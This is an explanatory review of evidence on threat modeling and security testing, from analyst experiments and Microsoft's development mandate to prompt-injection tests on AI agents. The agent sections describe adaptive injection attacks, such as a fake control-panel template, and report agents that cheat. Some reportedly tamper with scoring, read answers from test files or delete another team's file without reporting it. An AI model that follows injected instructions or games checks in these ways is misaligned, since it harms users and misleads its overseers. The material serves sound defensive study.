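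This estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that every threat was equally easy to find. The true total is probably higher if both teams noticed the same obvious threats and missed the same obscure ones. It could be lower if the two methods led the teams to examine different parts of the system. Even so, the estimate fits the Leuven finding that one team usually misses more than half of the threats. For an important product, having two small groups work separately and then merge their lists may be a better use of time than one large meeting, although none of these experiments tested this directly.

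### Language models as analysts

Another way to obtain an answer key is to analyse software with known flaws. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) used two applications built to be vulnerable so that people could practise security testing. One was a cloud system with 7 known flaws and the other was a banking application with 63. The researchers compared Microsoft's threat modeling tool, which applies fixed rules to a diagram, with their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which uses the language model GPT-5. Both tools received only diagrams and documentation. For each flaw, an expert then checked whether at least one reported threat described it.

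ThreMoLIA covered all 7 flaws in the cloud system, and Microsoft's tool covered 4. For the bank, Microsoft's tool covered 35 of the 63 flaws. ThreMoLIA covered 46 when it had only the data flow diagram, and 58 when the researchers added documentation and merged the results from two different prompts. Microsoft's tool missed all 10 flaws in the bank's AI customer support, while ThreMoLIA's best result included all of them. That result also did better on the other 53 flaws, covering 48 while Microsoft's tool covered 35.

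The researchers did not count false alarms. They argue that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching flaw. That is reasonable, but it means a tool that listed every known kind of attack would get full marks. GPT-5 might also have learned about the two applications in training, though the researchers renamed them to reduce this risk. The result is good evidence that a language model can suggest many relevant threats from a diagram, but it doesn't show how much work a team would need to do to separate those threats from the rest.

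Tests that compare language models with people have been less favourable to the models. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti et al., 2025) collected 56 threat models from six tools, covering two systems that use biometric authentication, and compared them with lists by novices and experts. The tools performed poorly overall and were weakest at finding the threats that experts had identified. The prompt affected the results about as much as the model did. Because the human lists served as the answer key, a valid threat that no person had listed would not have counted as a match.

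Results look much better under an easier marking scheme. In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5-mini met every criterion for a security report that included finding and documenting threats. Five distinct, fully documented threats were enough for the top mark on that part. The Leuven teams found 21 threats on average but missed most of those in the answer key.

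Scores are harder to interpret when other software assigns them. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a tool that generates threats and attack trees. An automated panel gave its 84 threat statements an average score of 0.63. The statements scored lower for technical accuracy (0.59) than for relevance (0.72), partly because some exaggerated the danger or mentioned components that the analyzed system did not appear to have. An automated panel may miss the same problems as the tool it scores, and *ThreatForest* leaves the final check to human experts.

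Some studies test the narrower skill of sorting known threats into categories. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025), in *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, gave five models six threats to 5G mobile networks and asked which STRIDE categories applied to each. The best model's accuracy was 72%, but a program that always answered "no" would have scored 61%, because only 14 of the 36 correct answers were "yes".

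The models often missed indirect consequences. They classed eavesdropping as information disclosure but rarely noted that an attacker could replay the captured traffic, which would add spoofing and tampering. Some of their other errors are debatable. Every model classed a fake network component that impersonates a real one as spoofing, but the answer key listed only information disclosure. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy acknowledge that other classifications may also be valid.

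Newer models have replaced all five, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026), a follow-up, used the same six threats but tested only small open models, with one to eight billion parameters. The best scored about 69% on a measure that combines precision and recall, while answering "yes" to everything would have scored 56%. Extra training on security or telecommunications texts did not consistently help. These results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Stronger models have also replaced GPT-5, so the scores probably understate what automated analysis can now do.

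### From a list of threats to a safer design

These experiments measure how well analysts find threats, but not whether finding them prevents harm. They all end with a list of threats. No team had to persuade a manager to delay a launch, and nobody attacked a finished product to see whether the analysis had helped. Even in Adamov and colleagues' experiment, where the test applications had flaws from the start, those flaws remained after the analysis.

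In the third year of the Leuven study, the teams wrote security requirements both before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, every team assumed that the system would check users' identities, without saying how, and none of their access rules covered deleting information. After the analysis, they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, encrypted login details and sessions that expire. They also required the system to prove its identity to customers, and some added encryption of stored data in case an insider got around the access rules.

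Those requirements would probably have led to a safer system, though some were too tied to particular technical solutions. The teams had also worked on the problem before, so they might have improved without STRIDE. Scandariato and colleagues call these observations preliminary and recommend a controlled experiment, in which a comparison group would spend the same time revising its requirements without STRIDE.

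## What attack tests on agents reveal before release

The experiments on analysts produced lists of possible threats. Attack tests on a working agent show whether a threat leads to harm, at least in the situations the testers chose.

### How a test works

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 post by staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a typical test design. The testers used AgentDojo, an open-source framework with four simulated settings (an office, a travel service, the messaging service Slack and a bank), each with its own tools. In every scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and while working on it the agent reads material that contains an instruction to do something harmful. For example, a mail assistant might be asked to summarise the morning's messages, one of which contains an instruction to send a login code to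 a stranger.

Testers need to measure both the share of user tasks the agent completes and the share of attacks that succeed, because an agent that refused every request would resist every attack but complete no tasks.

The results depend on what counts as a successful attack. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, 19.6% of attacks compromised the agent according to a language model judge, and 15.4% according to a set of fixed checks. Injections also reduced the share of user tasks that agents completed.

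### Competitions and developers' own figures

In public competitions, large numbers of people look for attacks. Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security testing, ran one for a month with the UK's AI Security Institute (Gray Swan, 2025). Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out 44 kinds of harmful behaviour, and about 62,000 of them (3.4%) worked.

*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a later competition that covered only prompt injection and had a stricter condition for success. An attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and also hid it from the user. Over three weeks, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, which included email assistants, shopping bots and coding agents. They succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini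 2.5 Pro, and participants kept finding new successful attacks at a roughly constant rate until the end.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models in the competition, so a team can't assume that a more capable model is safer. Within the Claude family, though, the larger models did better than the smaller ones.

Dziemian argues that even a 0.5% success rate is serious for an agent that reads thousands of outside texts a day, but that rate applies only to attempted attacks, not to everything the agent reads. The mail assistant's illustrative risk estimate uses a 2% success rate, which is within the competition's range.

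Developers also publish their own figures. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October 2026 results for that model, which scored 99.99% for resisting direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13% for resisting instructions hidden in outside content. The lower figure matters more for a mail assistant because anyone can send it a message.

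Comparing such figures can mislead a team choosing between models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test that Gray Swan ran for the model's developer, using records of 85 real coding and personal-assistant sessions. An automated attacker inserted an injection where an outsider could plausibly reach, and the testers replayed the session from that point with the new model. The report warns that a replay can produce unexpected behaviour when the new model differs from the original. The attacker had also trained against Claude models, so its attacks may work better against some models than others.

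### What happens when attackers adapt or try again

Testing an agent with a fixed set of attacks mostly measures its resistance to known attacks. CAISI tested an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks much better than its predecessor had, with the strongest succeeding 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tried them on others they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the product.

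*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with newer models. The researchers collected more than 32,000 injections from web pages that a commercial browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. For each of 1,024 tasks, they first tried the original injection. If it failed, other models analyzed the agent's actions and rewrote the attack, for up to 64 attempts in total. The table shows the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded. Some attacks aimed only to change the agent's answer, and others to make it change something with a tool.

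| Model running the agent | Original attack | After adaptation | Adapted, to change the answer | Adapted, to change something with a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
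| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

Repetition alone can't explain these increases. Sending Kimi K2 the original injections 64 times, in independent attempts, would have succeeded on less than a third of the tasks, while the rewritten attacks succeeded on 95%.

The original attacks look weak partly because Chen and colleagues began with pages that a classifier had flagged or that contained known warning signs, so their collection probably has too few of the subtlest attacks. The seven models also didn't include the strongest available in October 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. Still, a team that tested GPT-5.5 only with the original injections would have measured a success rate of 0.5%, even though a persistent attacker could reach 65%.

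Repeating an attack can also make it more likely to succeed, because a model may respond differently to the same input. When CAISI tried five harmful tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, almost all of the attacks would have succeeded at least once. The smaller rise suggests that the agent resisted some attacks consistently and others only by luck. A team can tell the two apart by repeating each test.

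An attack that works on one product may work on others. Gray Swan took 2,679 successful attacks from its 2026 competition and re-ran them against all 13 models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others, depending on the model, while attacks that had beaten weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. One attack template, which presented the situation as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

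The number of successful attacks is a poor measure of how thorough a test was because, as Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, a large collection may contain one attack many times over. Testers also learn more if they know what made an attack succeed. In *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, Salbego (2026) presents a method from a study of 14 models that adapts the attack but changes only one variable at a time. If a tester changes the wording and the agent's tools together, nobody can tell which change affected the result.

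### Tests of harm without an attacker

An agent can also do harm while trying to finish an ordinary task. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios with no planted hostile instructions. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists three kinds of cheating: tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

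GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models from the same developer can also differ widely. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released six days earlier, in 18.6%. A product team could therefore change its risk considerably by switching models, without changing its diagram.

The headline of Cawley's (2026) article on the tracker, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, gives one reason to care about these results. The inference is plausible, but the scores only measure behaviour in the 25 scenarios. A team building a mail assistant would get more direct evidence by setting its own traps, such as asking the assistant to forward a message that doesn't exist.

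Clear instructions reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With no warning, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from the test system's files. The strictest instructions included a list of forbidden behaviour and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. They cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one of the warnings. Cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test system. A team that bans one shortcut in an agent's instructions should therefore check whether the agent has found another.

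Estimates of cheating depend on how well the testers can detect it. Kouremetis contrasts these results with an earlier audit by NIST, a US government agency, that found cheating in only 0.3% of the records from a cybersecurity benchmark. NIST had people confirm each case but warned that its software could have missed others. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also used a language model to look for cheating and treats its own results as lower bounds.

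### What a test adds to a threat list

The mail assistant's diagram produced 40 threats to consider but didn't show which were likely. Attack tests can supply some of that information, though the team still has to judge the impact of each threat. CAISI's five attack tasks included sending a harmless email to an unknown recipient, running a malicious program and stealing the user's largest files. Running the malicious program had a high success rate and severe consequences, which makes it an obvious priority. Stealing the files succeeded less often, but CAISI argues that the harm would be great enough to justify protection anyway.

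Tests also reveal attack methods that a data flow diagram can't. A diagram of a mail assistant would show that a stranger's text reaches the model, but not that a fake control panel is an effective attack. The team may not need to know the exact method if its controls work against any hostile text, but the method matters if the team relies on a filter or on the model's training.

The threat list is just as useful to the testers, who can use it to find attacks that standard tests leave out. AgentDojo's standard scenarios did not include running malicious programs, stealing data in bulk or sending personalised phishing emails, so CAISI added them. The agent often followed the instructions in all three. A team that ran only the standard scenarios would have had no results for some of its worst threats.

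Averages from public benchmarks are a weak substitute for testing the product itself. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, but 49.1% and 36.5% of the time on two security-related tasks. Agents were evidently no more careful when a task concerned security. Results also depend on the product's own permissions.

### Training and filtering compared with restricting the agent

Teams can try to make the model recognise hostile text, or they can limit what the agent can do after reading it. OpenAI took the first approach when it retrained its browser agent. But Zorz reports research in which training agents on more injection attacks left them easier to hijack.

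A filter can also recognise hostile text and block a page or message before the agent reads it. Chen and colleagues tested 16 models as filters. GPT-6 Astra had the best balance of precision and recall among the general-purpose models, but it flagged about 14–15% of harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4–5% of them but had a worse balance. A small detector that the researchers trained did better than any of the general-purpose models. It flagged between 1.4% and 7.4% of harmless pages, depending on the page's format, and cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the leading models. However, it had an advantage because its training data came from the same collection as the test pages.

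Even a low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work when attacks are rare. If 10 of every million messages a month are hostile, as in the mail assistant's risk estimate, a filter that wrongly flags 1.4% of harmless messages would hold up about 14,000 of them to catch at most 10 attacks. Ordinary mail might cause fewer false alarms than the test pages, many of which contained legitimate instructions, but the team would have to measure this.

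An agent that can recognise an attack may still follow it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model flagged that injection in a separate test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages. Its rate in the table above is only 2.1%, probably because that test counted only attacks that achieved the attacker's whole goal, while this one counted any response that followed the injection. A team should therefore not rely on an agent to protect itself from injections in what it reads.

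CaMeL, a design from 2025, takes the restrictive approach. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of the steps to take. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside text. Like the temporary copies in Kravchenko and colleagues' system, it can return only values. Ordinary code runs the program and tracks where each value came from, so it can block private data from going to an address that a stranger supplied.

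Design patterns that other researchers published in 2025 apply the same principle in simpler ways. For example, an agent can commit to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside text. If the user asks the mail assistant to answer one message, a hostile instruction in that message could affect the wording of the reply but could not add a second email to the plan. This makes the assistant less flexible, because it also can't change its plan when a message gives it a legitimate reason to.

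*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested such restrictions, enforced outside the model, and found that they reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time, whereas adaptation multiplied the success rate against the browser agents many times over. These results are encouraging, but the study tested only one small model, and a different attacker might have found a way round the limits.

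EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* reports on Peters-Gill and colleagues' version of CaMeL for groups of agents. In one benchmark, no attack succeeded. In another, the task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than with safeguards on each agent separately. That is a small drop, but the comparison was with agents that already had protection, so it doesn't show how much completion falls when an unprotected agent is restricted. That drop can be large if the design blocks an agent without offering it another way to continue, as Kravchenko and colleagues found in their simulated office tasks.

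Restrictions on tools also fail to stop some attacks. In tests by Chen and colleagues, attackers found it easier to change an agent's answer than to make it use a tool. A mail assistant that can't send anything could still give its user a false summary. Shahriar and colleagues surveyed 274 papers and found no type of defence that did well on all four of resistance to attack, coverage, overhead and ease of scaling. Stronger protection consistently made agents slower and more expensive to run.

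### Which defence stops which threat

Products often combine several defences, and a single score can't show which of them stop the attacks. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) separates their effects by testing four versions of a simple simulated service. The first had no defences. The second refused requests that contained known attack phrases. The third capped the length of answers and the number of requests per second, and allowed only one model. The fourth had all of these defences, required a login to see the list of tools, and removed passwords and personal data from requests and answers. An automated scanner ran 17 kinds of probe, covering five of the ten risks on OWASP's list for language-model applications. The table shows the number of weaknesses it found.

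| OWASP risk | No defences | Phrase filter | Usage limits | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leaks of the developer's instructions | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlimited consumption of resources | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

The usage limits look surprisingly effective, given that they weren't designed to recognise a jailbreak or protect a password. Maiorano explains that the limit on requests cut off the scanner before it reached the step that would have leaked sensitive information. A patient attacker might avoid the limit by sending requests more slowly.

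The phrase filter blocked every jailbreak in its original wording. When a language model reworded the attacks without changing their purpose, the filter's block rate fell by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and 25 points for leaks of the developer's instructions. Rewording made no difference to the usage limits, because they don't depend on what a request says.

Only the full set of defences dealt with excessive agency, the risk most relevant to an agentic product. But the probes for it checked only whether an outsider could see the service's tools without logging in. A mail assistant could pass that check and still have far more power than it needs. The services were also simple programs with fixed responses, so the table is better evidence about how to test defences one at a time than about how well they would protect a real agent.

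### How far a team can rely on a pass

A good test result applies only to the scenarios tested. Shahriar and colleagues found many benchmarks for attacks that arrive through the user's request or a tool's output, but few for messages between agents or for the step where an agent checks its own work. Baek and colleagues report that published tests use different measures of success and seldom test defences against adaptive attacks. Single-session tests also miss slow attacks, such as memory poisoning.

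A model may also behave better if it recognises that it is in a test. This is less likely if testers use real web pages and records of real sessions instead of invented ones. Connecting the test to live systems would make it fully realistic but would also create new risks. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes agents in an outside evaluation probing a real website. Bad behaviour may also become harder to detect. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that more capable models could find ways of cheating that are harder to notice.

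A passing result also goes out of date when the model or tools change. Even if the product stays the same, attackers keep learning. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public challenge in which participants kept revising their injections, is one template for continued testing. Gray Swan plans to update its injection benchmark every quarter with new competitions.

A product team can keep every attack that has worked and run it again after each change to the model, instructions or tools. It should also give testers time to devise new attacks, because rerunning old ones only checks whether past faults have returned. The record of each test should state the versions tested, the agent's permissions, the number of attempts allowed and whether the attacker could adapt. Without those details, readers can't tell whether "0.5% of attacks succeeded" reflects a strong defence or an easy test.

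## What happened to vulnerabilities when organisations reviewed earlier

Attack tests show how an agent behaves before release. To learn whether earlier review leaves fewer weaknesses in released products, researchers need records from organisations that made that change. Microsoft published such records after it made threat modeling part of a compulsory development process.

### Microsoft's mandate and its results

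Naraine (2005) reports in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* that Michael Howard, a security manager at Microsoft, called the process "absolutely mandatory" and said the directive came from Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer. The process covered about 90% of the products Microsoft shipped. Everyone who developed software had to take security training every year, and the company tracked compliance up to its vice presidents.

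In an interview published by Microsoft (2005), Howard listed commitment from top management as the first and most important element of the process. The others included training, tools that scan code for common mistakes, a central group of security advisers, and threat modeling from the earliest design stages.

Windows Server 2003 was the first Microsoft operating system to go through large portions of the process. In its first year, it had 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities than Windows 2000 in the same period. Naraine reports 62 security bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Server 2003, but doesn't say what period each count covers. Microsoft issues these bulletins when it fixes flaws, and one bulletin can cover several flaws.

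Windows Vista went through the whole process. Jeff Jones, a security strategist at Microsoft, compared Vista's first year with the first year of Windows XP, released in 2001. The table combines figures from Jones's report as given by ITBusiness.ca and by Wilson in *Windows Vista Security One Year Later*, a post on Microsoft's blog.

| First year on sale | Windows XP | Windows Vista |
|---|---|---|
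| Vulnerabilities fixed | 65 | 36 |
| Vulnerabilities known but not fixed | 54 | 30 |
| Total | 119 | 66 |
| Security bulletins | 30 | 17 |
| Days on which Microsoft released updates | 26 | 9 |

Computerworld's *Microsoft* gives XP's total as 129, but Wilson's figures add up to 122. Vista's total is between 45% and 49% lower, depending on which XP figure is right.

The fall in update days is less impressive than it looks. By the time Vista came out, Microsoft was releasing updates once a month, so update days would have fallen to about 12 even if the number of flaws had stayed the same.

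### What could explain the fall

Threat modeling may have caused some of the improvement, but Microsoft changed its training, tools and management at the same time. If any single practice had been decisive, products that used more of it should have improved more. The published figures can't be used to check this because they count different things. Serious flaws fell by 63% in Server 2003, which went through only part of the process, while total flaws fell by about half in Vista, which went through all of it.

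Vista also benefited from years of repairs to XP. Jimmy Kuo of Microsoft's Malware Protection Center explained in Channel Insider's *Microsoft Reports Vista Less Prone to Vulnerabilities* that Vista incorporated all of XP's service packs, large collections of fixes. Many flaws found in XP were therefore fixed in Vista before it went on sale. Vista would have had this advantage even if Microsoft had never adopted threat modeling.

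Microsoft also counted the vulnerabilities itself, and it had a commercial interest in the result. According to Softpedia's *The Ultimate Reason to Upgrade to Vista*, security was a main theme of Vista's $500 million advertising campaign. Two outside analysts interviewed by Computerworld agreed that Vista was more secure than XP, but both questioned the value of counting bugs. One of them, Andrew Storms, rejected Jones's comparison of Vista with Linux and Mac OS X because the systems differed in too many ways.

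Fewer people may also have been looking for flaws in Vista. A critic quoted in SC Magazine's *Microsoft Vista safer in first year than other operating systems* knew of no business that used it, and argued that malware writers therefore had no reason to target it. The number of known flaws grew with time. Visual Studio Magazine's *Vista Has Fewest Vulnerabilities at 6-Month Mark* (2007) reported 12 after six months, and Microsoft had fixed 36 by the end of the year.

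But researchers also seem to have been searching harder in general. A Microsoft report on the first half of 2007 found that they were discovering more vulnerabilities in software from all vendors. If Vista received its share of this extra attention, its lower count is more impressive than the comparison with XP suggests. Nobody measured how much time researchers spent on either system, so we can't correct for the difference.

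When some people called the Vista result a fluke, Microsoft replied that vulnerabilities had also fallen in its database product, SQL Server. A second product with the same pattern makes coincidence less likely, but the SQL Server team worked under the same mandate and with the same tools, so its results don't show which part of the process helped.

### Fewer flaws and less harm

One of the main benefits of good design is that the remaining flaws do less damage, which a count of vulnerabilities can miss. Microsoft's *Security* describes a flaw that the company rated critical on older versions of Windows but only important on Vista, because Vista restricted what programs could do without the user's permission. The flaw counts once on each system, although it was more dangerous on the older ones. Wilson notes that 12 of Vista's first 23 security bulletins described a smaller impact for people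 who used the computer without administrator rights. Threat modeling can lead to such restrictions, because a team that expects some attacks to succeed has a reason to limit what those attacks can reach.

Microsoft's closest measure of actual harm was malware infections. Wilson reports that Vista had 60% fewer infections than XP Service Pack 2 in the first half of 2007. Infections are better evidence about users' safety than a count of flaws, but Vista had gone on sale to businesses only at the end of November 2006, so the computers running it had had less time to pick up malware. Attackers also had more to gain from targeting XP, which had more users.

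Attackers can also turn to other software on the same computer. Secunia (2010), a company that tracked vulnerabilities, described flaws in third-party programs as a growing threat to users. It also concluded that the software industry as a whole still could not produce software with substantially fewer vulnerabilities, despite considerable investment in security. Secunia sold information about vulnerabilities, so it had an interest in saying this. But if attackers did move from Windows to the programs running on it, a safer Windows would have prevented fewer incidents than the drop in Windows flaws suggests.

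The Microsoft figures make it likely that the whole programme, backed by senior executives, reduced the number of flaws in the company's products. They don't show how large a reduction would have come from threat modeling alone, or how many incidents it prevented.

### The New York City study

The experiments with analysts ended once the participants had listed threats. Stevens and colleagues studied what people did next, in New York City. In 2017 they taught the Center of Gravity method to 25 people, more than a third of the staff, at the organisation that defends the city's computer systems. None had applied a threat modeling method before. Each took a one-hour class and then had an hour to apply the method to their own work. On average, they completed a defence plan in 37 minutes.

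The plans contained 147 proposed mitigations. In their summary, Stevens and colleagues describe 64% of them as new, but that figure includes improvements to existing defences. Participants said that 33% were new, 31% would improve existing defences, and 36% were already in place. Two of the organisation's leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats they described, and that 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately. The leaders also spotted and rejected a plan from a fictitious participant that the researchers had slipped in.

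A week after the sessions, staff turned a wall of their main meeting room into a board of urgent priorities, which they worked through in two-week periods. Within 120 days, the organisation had introduced eight kinds of control, and the researchers measured the results of three.

| Control | Extent | Result after 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors on computers that nobody had monitored | 1,331 sensors | Staff dealt with 541 intrusion attempts, including 194 of high or critical severity |
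| A second step at login | 80 accounts | The extra step stopped attackers from taking over five privileged accounts |
| An invitation to outside researchers to look for flaws | 17 researchers for 24 hours | They found three unknown flaws in a public web server, which staff then fixed |

The five accounts are the clearest success. The attackers failed at the second login step, which these accounts did not have before the study. An existing limit on password attempts stopped attackers from entering two other accounts, and the researchers did not credit threat modeling with those.

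The 541 intrusion attempts are harder to interpret. The engineer in charge of the sensors said any of them could have led to a successful attack or an outage, but this doesn't mean all of them would have. Nobody had monitored these computers before, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. Some of the attempts may have been repeat infections of computers that attackers had already compromised. If the city had compared recorded intrusions before and after the training, the new sensors would have made security appear to get worse.

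The study had no control group. The city might have added a second login step anyway, or an ordinary checklist might have prompted the same decision. Participants had volunteered, worked closely with the researchers and knew that their leaders were interested, all of which could have made them more active than usual. Stevens and colleagues point out that the organisation had not taken some of these basic measures even though it already followed the required security standards. That makes it plausible that the exercise prompted the changes, but it doesn't show that threat modeling works better than another structured discussion of the same length.

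The city's systems were also already running, some of them for decades, so the study can't show what a team gains by reviewing a product before launch. It mainly shows that people with two hours of instruction and practice can propose useful changes, and that an organisation can carry out many of them within months when its leaders follow the progress.

### Why two studies of open-source software disagree

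Open-source projects offer far more cases to compare. Scorecard, a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation, checks a project's public code repository for signs of 18 security practices, such as reviewing each change to the code and actively maintaining the project. It scores most practices from 0 to 10 and combines the scores into an overall score.

Two studies compared these scores with vulnerabilities and reached opposite results: *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) and *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025).

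| | 2022 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | 2,422 in JavaScript and Python | 146,951 in JavaScript |
| Which packages | Only those with a reported vulnerability | Those that at least one other package used, with or without vulnerabilities |
| Vulnerabilities counted | All those ever reported in the package | Those still open in the project and the software it depended on |
| Adjustments | None for popularity or size | Age, size, downloads, contributors and number of dependencies |
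| Packages with higher scores had | More vulnerabilities | Fewer vulnerabilities |

In the 2022 study, each extra point on the overall score was associated with about 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities. The score explained only 4% of the variation between packages. Popularity may account for the result, since the average package in the study had 72 million downloads a year. Popular projects are more likely to have the staff to follow good practices, and more people look for flaws in them.

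The 2022 study could also have missed a benefit of good practices, because it would have left out any package that those practices had kept free of reported vulnerabilities.

The two studies also measured different things. A project that had fixed all ten of its reported vulnerabilities would count as having ten in the 2022 study and none in the 2025 study. A well-run project could therefore have more vulnerabilities than other projects by the first measure and fewer by the second. Zahan and Williams changed the sample, the measure and the adjustments together, so their results don't show which change reversed the sign.

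The 2025 study is stronger, but it does not establish that the practices made the software safer. Zahan and Williams interpret their main result as 1.4 fewer open vulnerabilities for each extra point. In their type of statistical model, that number normally describes a proportional change, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. They also matched high-scoring projects with similar low-scoring ones and again found fewer vulnerabilities in the high-scoring projects.

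Part of that relationship may be built into the score. One of Scorecard's 18 checks is whether a project has open vulnerabilities, and the overall score appears to include it. A project with many open vulnerabilities would then get a lower score even if the other practices had no effect on vulnerabilities.

Zahan and Williams also examined practices one at a time, which avoids this problem. Active maintenance, restrictions on who can change the main code, and having a software licence were each associated with fewer vulnerabilities. A licence can't prevent a security flaw, so this result suggests the study was partly measuring how well people ran their projects overall. Code review was associated with more vulnerabilities, perhaps because reviewers found flaws that would otherwise have stayed unknown.

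Results for repair speed were also mixed. In the matched comparison, projects with higher overall scores took about 75 days longer to replace vulnerable dependencies. High-scoring projects were faster than similar low-scoring projects when they were larger and newer, but slower when they were smaller and older.

Neither study tested threat modeling, because Scorecard doesn't check for it. The tool can detect a setting or a file in a repository, but not whether a team discussed its design and changed it as a result. The studies are useful here mainly because they show that the result can depend on which flaws are counted. Researchers who compared teams with and without threat modeling could also get a positive or negative result depending on whether they counted reported flaws or unfixed ones.

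### The claim that late fixes cost 100 times more

Computer Things' *I ****ing hate Science* (2021) describes how Laurent Bossavit searched for the study behind a widely used chart on the cost of fixing flaws and could not find one. Many articles use the chart to support the claim that a flaw costs 100 times as much to fix late in a project as at the start, a claim people often make to justify early review. The articles attribute the chart to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute", which, if it existed at all, was an internal training programme and not a research body.

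Another widely copied chart doesn't match its source. *Diseased disciplines*, a post about poor evidence in software research, traces it to a 1999 presentation by Robert Grady. Grady's chart showed how the cost of fixing a flaw after release depended on when it was introduced. Later writers cited him for a chart showing how the cost of fixing an early flaw depends on when it is found. Grady's figures also seem to come from a study published ten years earlier, which lacked accurate repair times and used averages from other studies instead.

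Some data supports the general claim that problems cost more to fix the later they are found. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traces most citations to a 1981 book by the software engineer Barry Boehm. Boehm used figures from large projects at IBM, the defence contractor TRW and two telephone companies in the 1970s, when programmers still used punch cards. Costs rose about a hundredfold in the larger projects, but much less in small ones. Menzies and colleagues also found a few later reports of large increases and others of small ones. On one missile defence system, for example, design changes took only about twice as much effort as changes made during coding and testing.

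Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had recorded when they introduced and removed each defect and how long they spent on the work. The researchers compared defects introduced at the same stage of a project but fixed at different times. The table gives the median time per defect in minutes, including the time to find it and check the repair.

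| Stage at which the defect arose | First review | Testing of single parts | Testing of combined parts | Testing of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 8 | 24 | Too few cases | Too few cases |
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Coding | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

Only the rise from 8 to 24 minutes for planning defects was statistically significant. Other repair times varied so much that chance could explain the differences. Slow repairs followed a similar pattern. For requirements defects, 90% of repairs took at most 42 minutes in the first review and at most 126 minutes in testing of the whole system, but this increase was not statistically significant.

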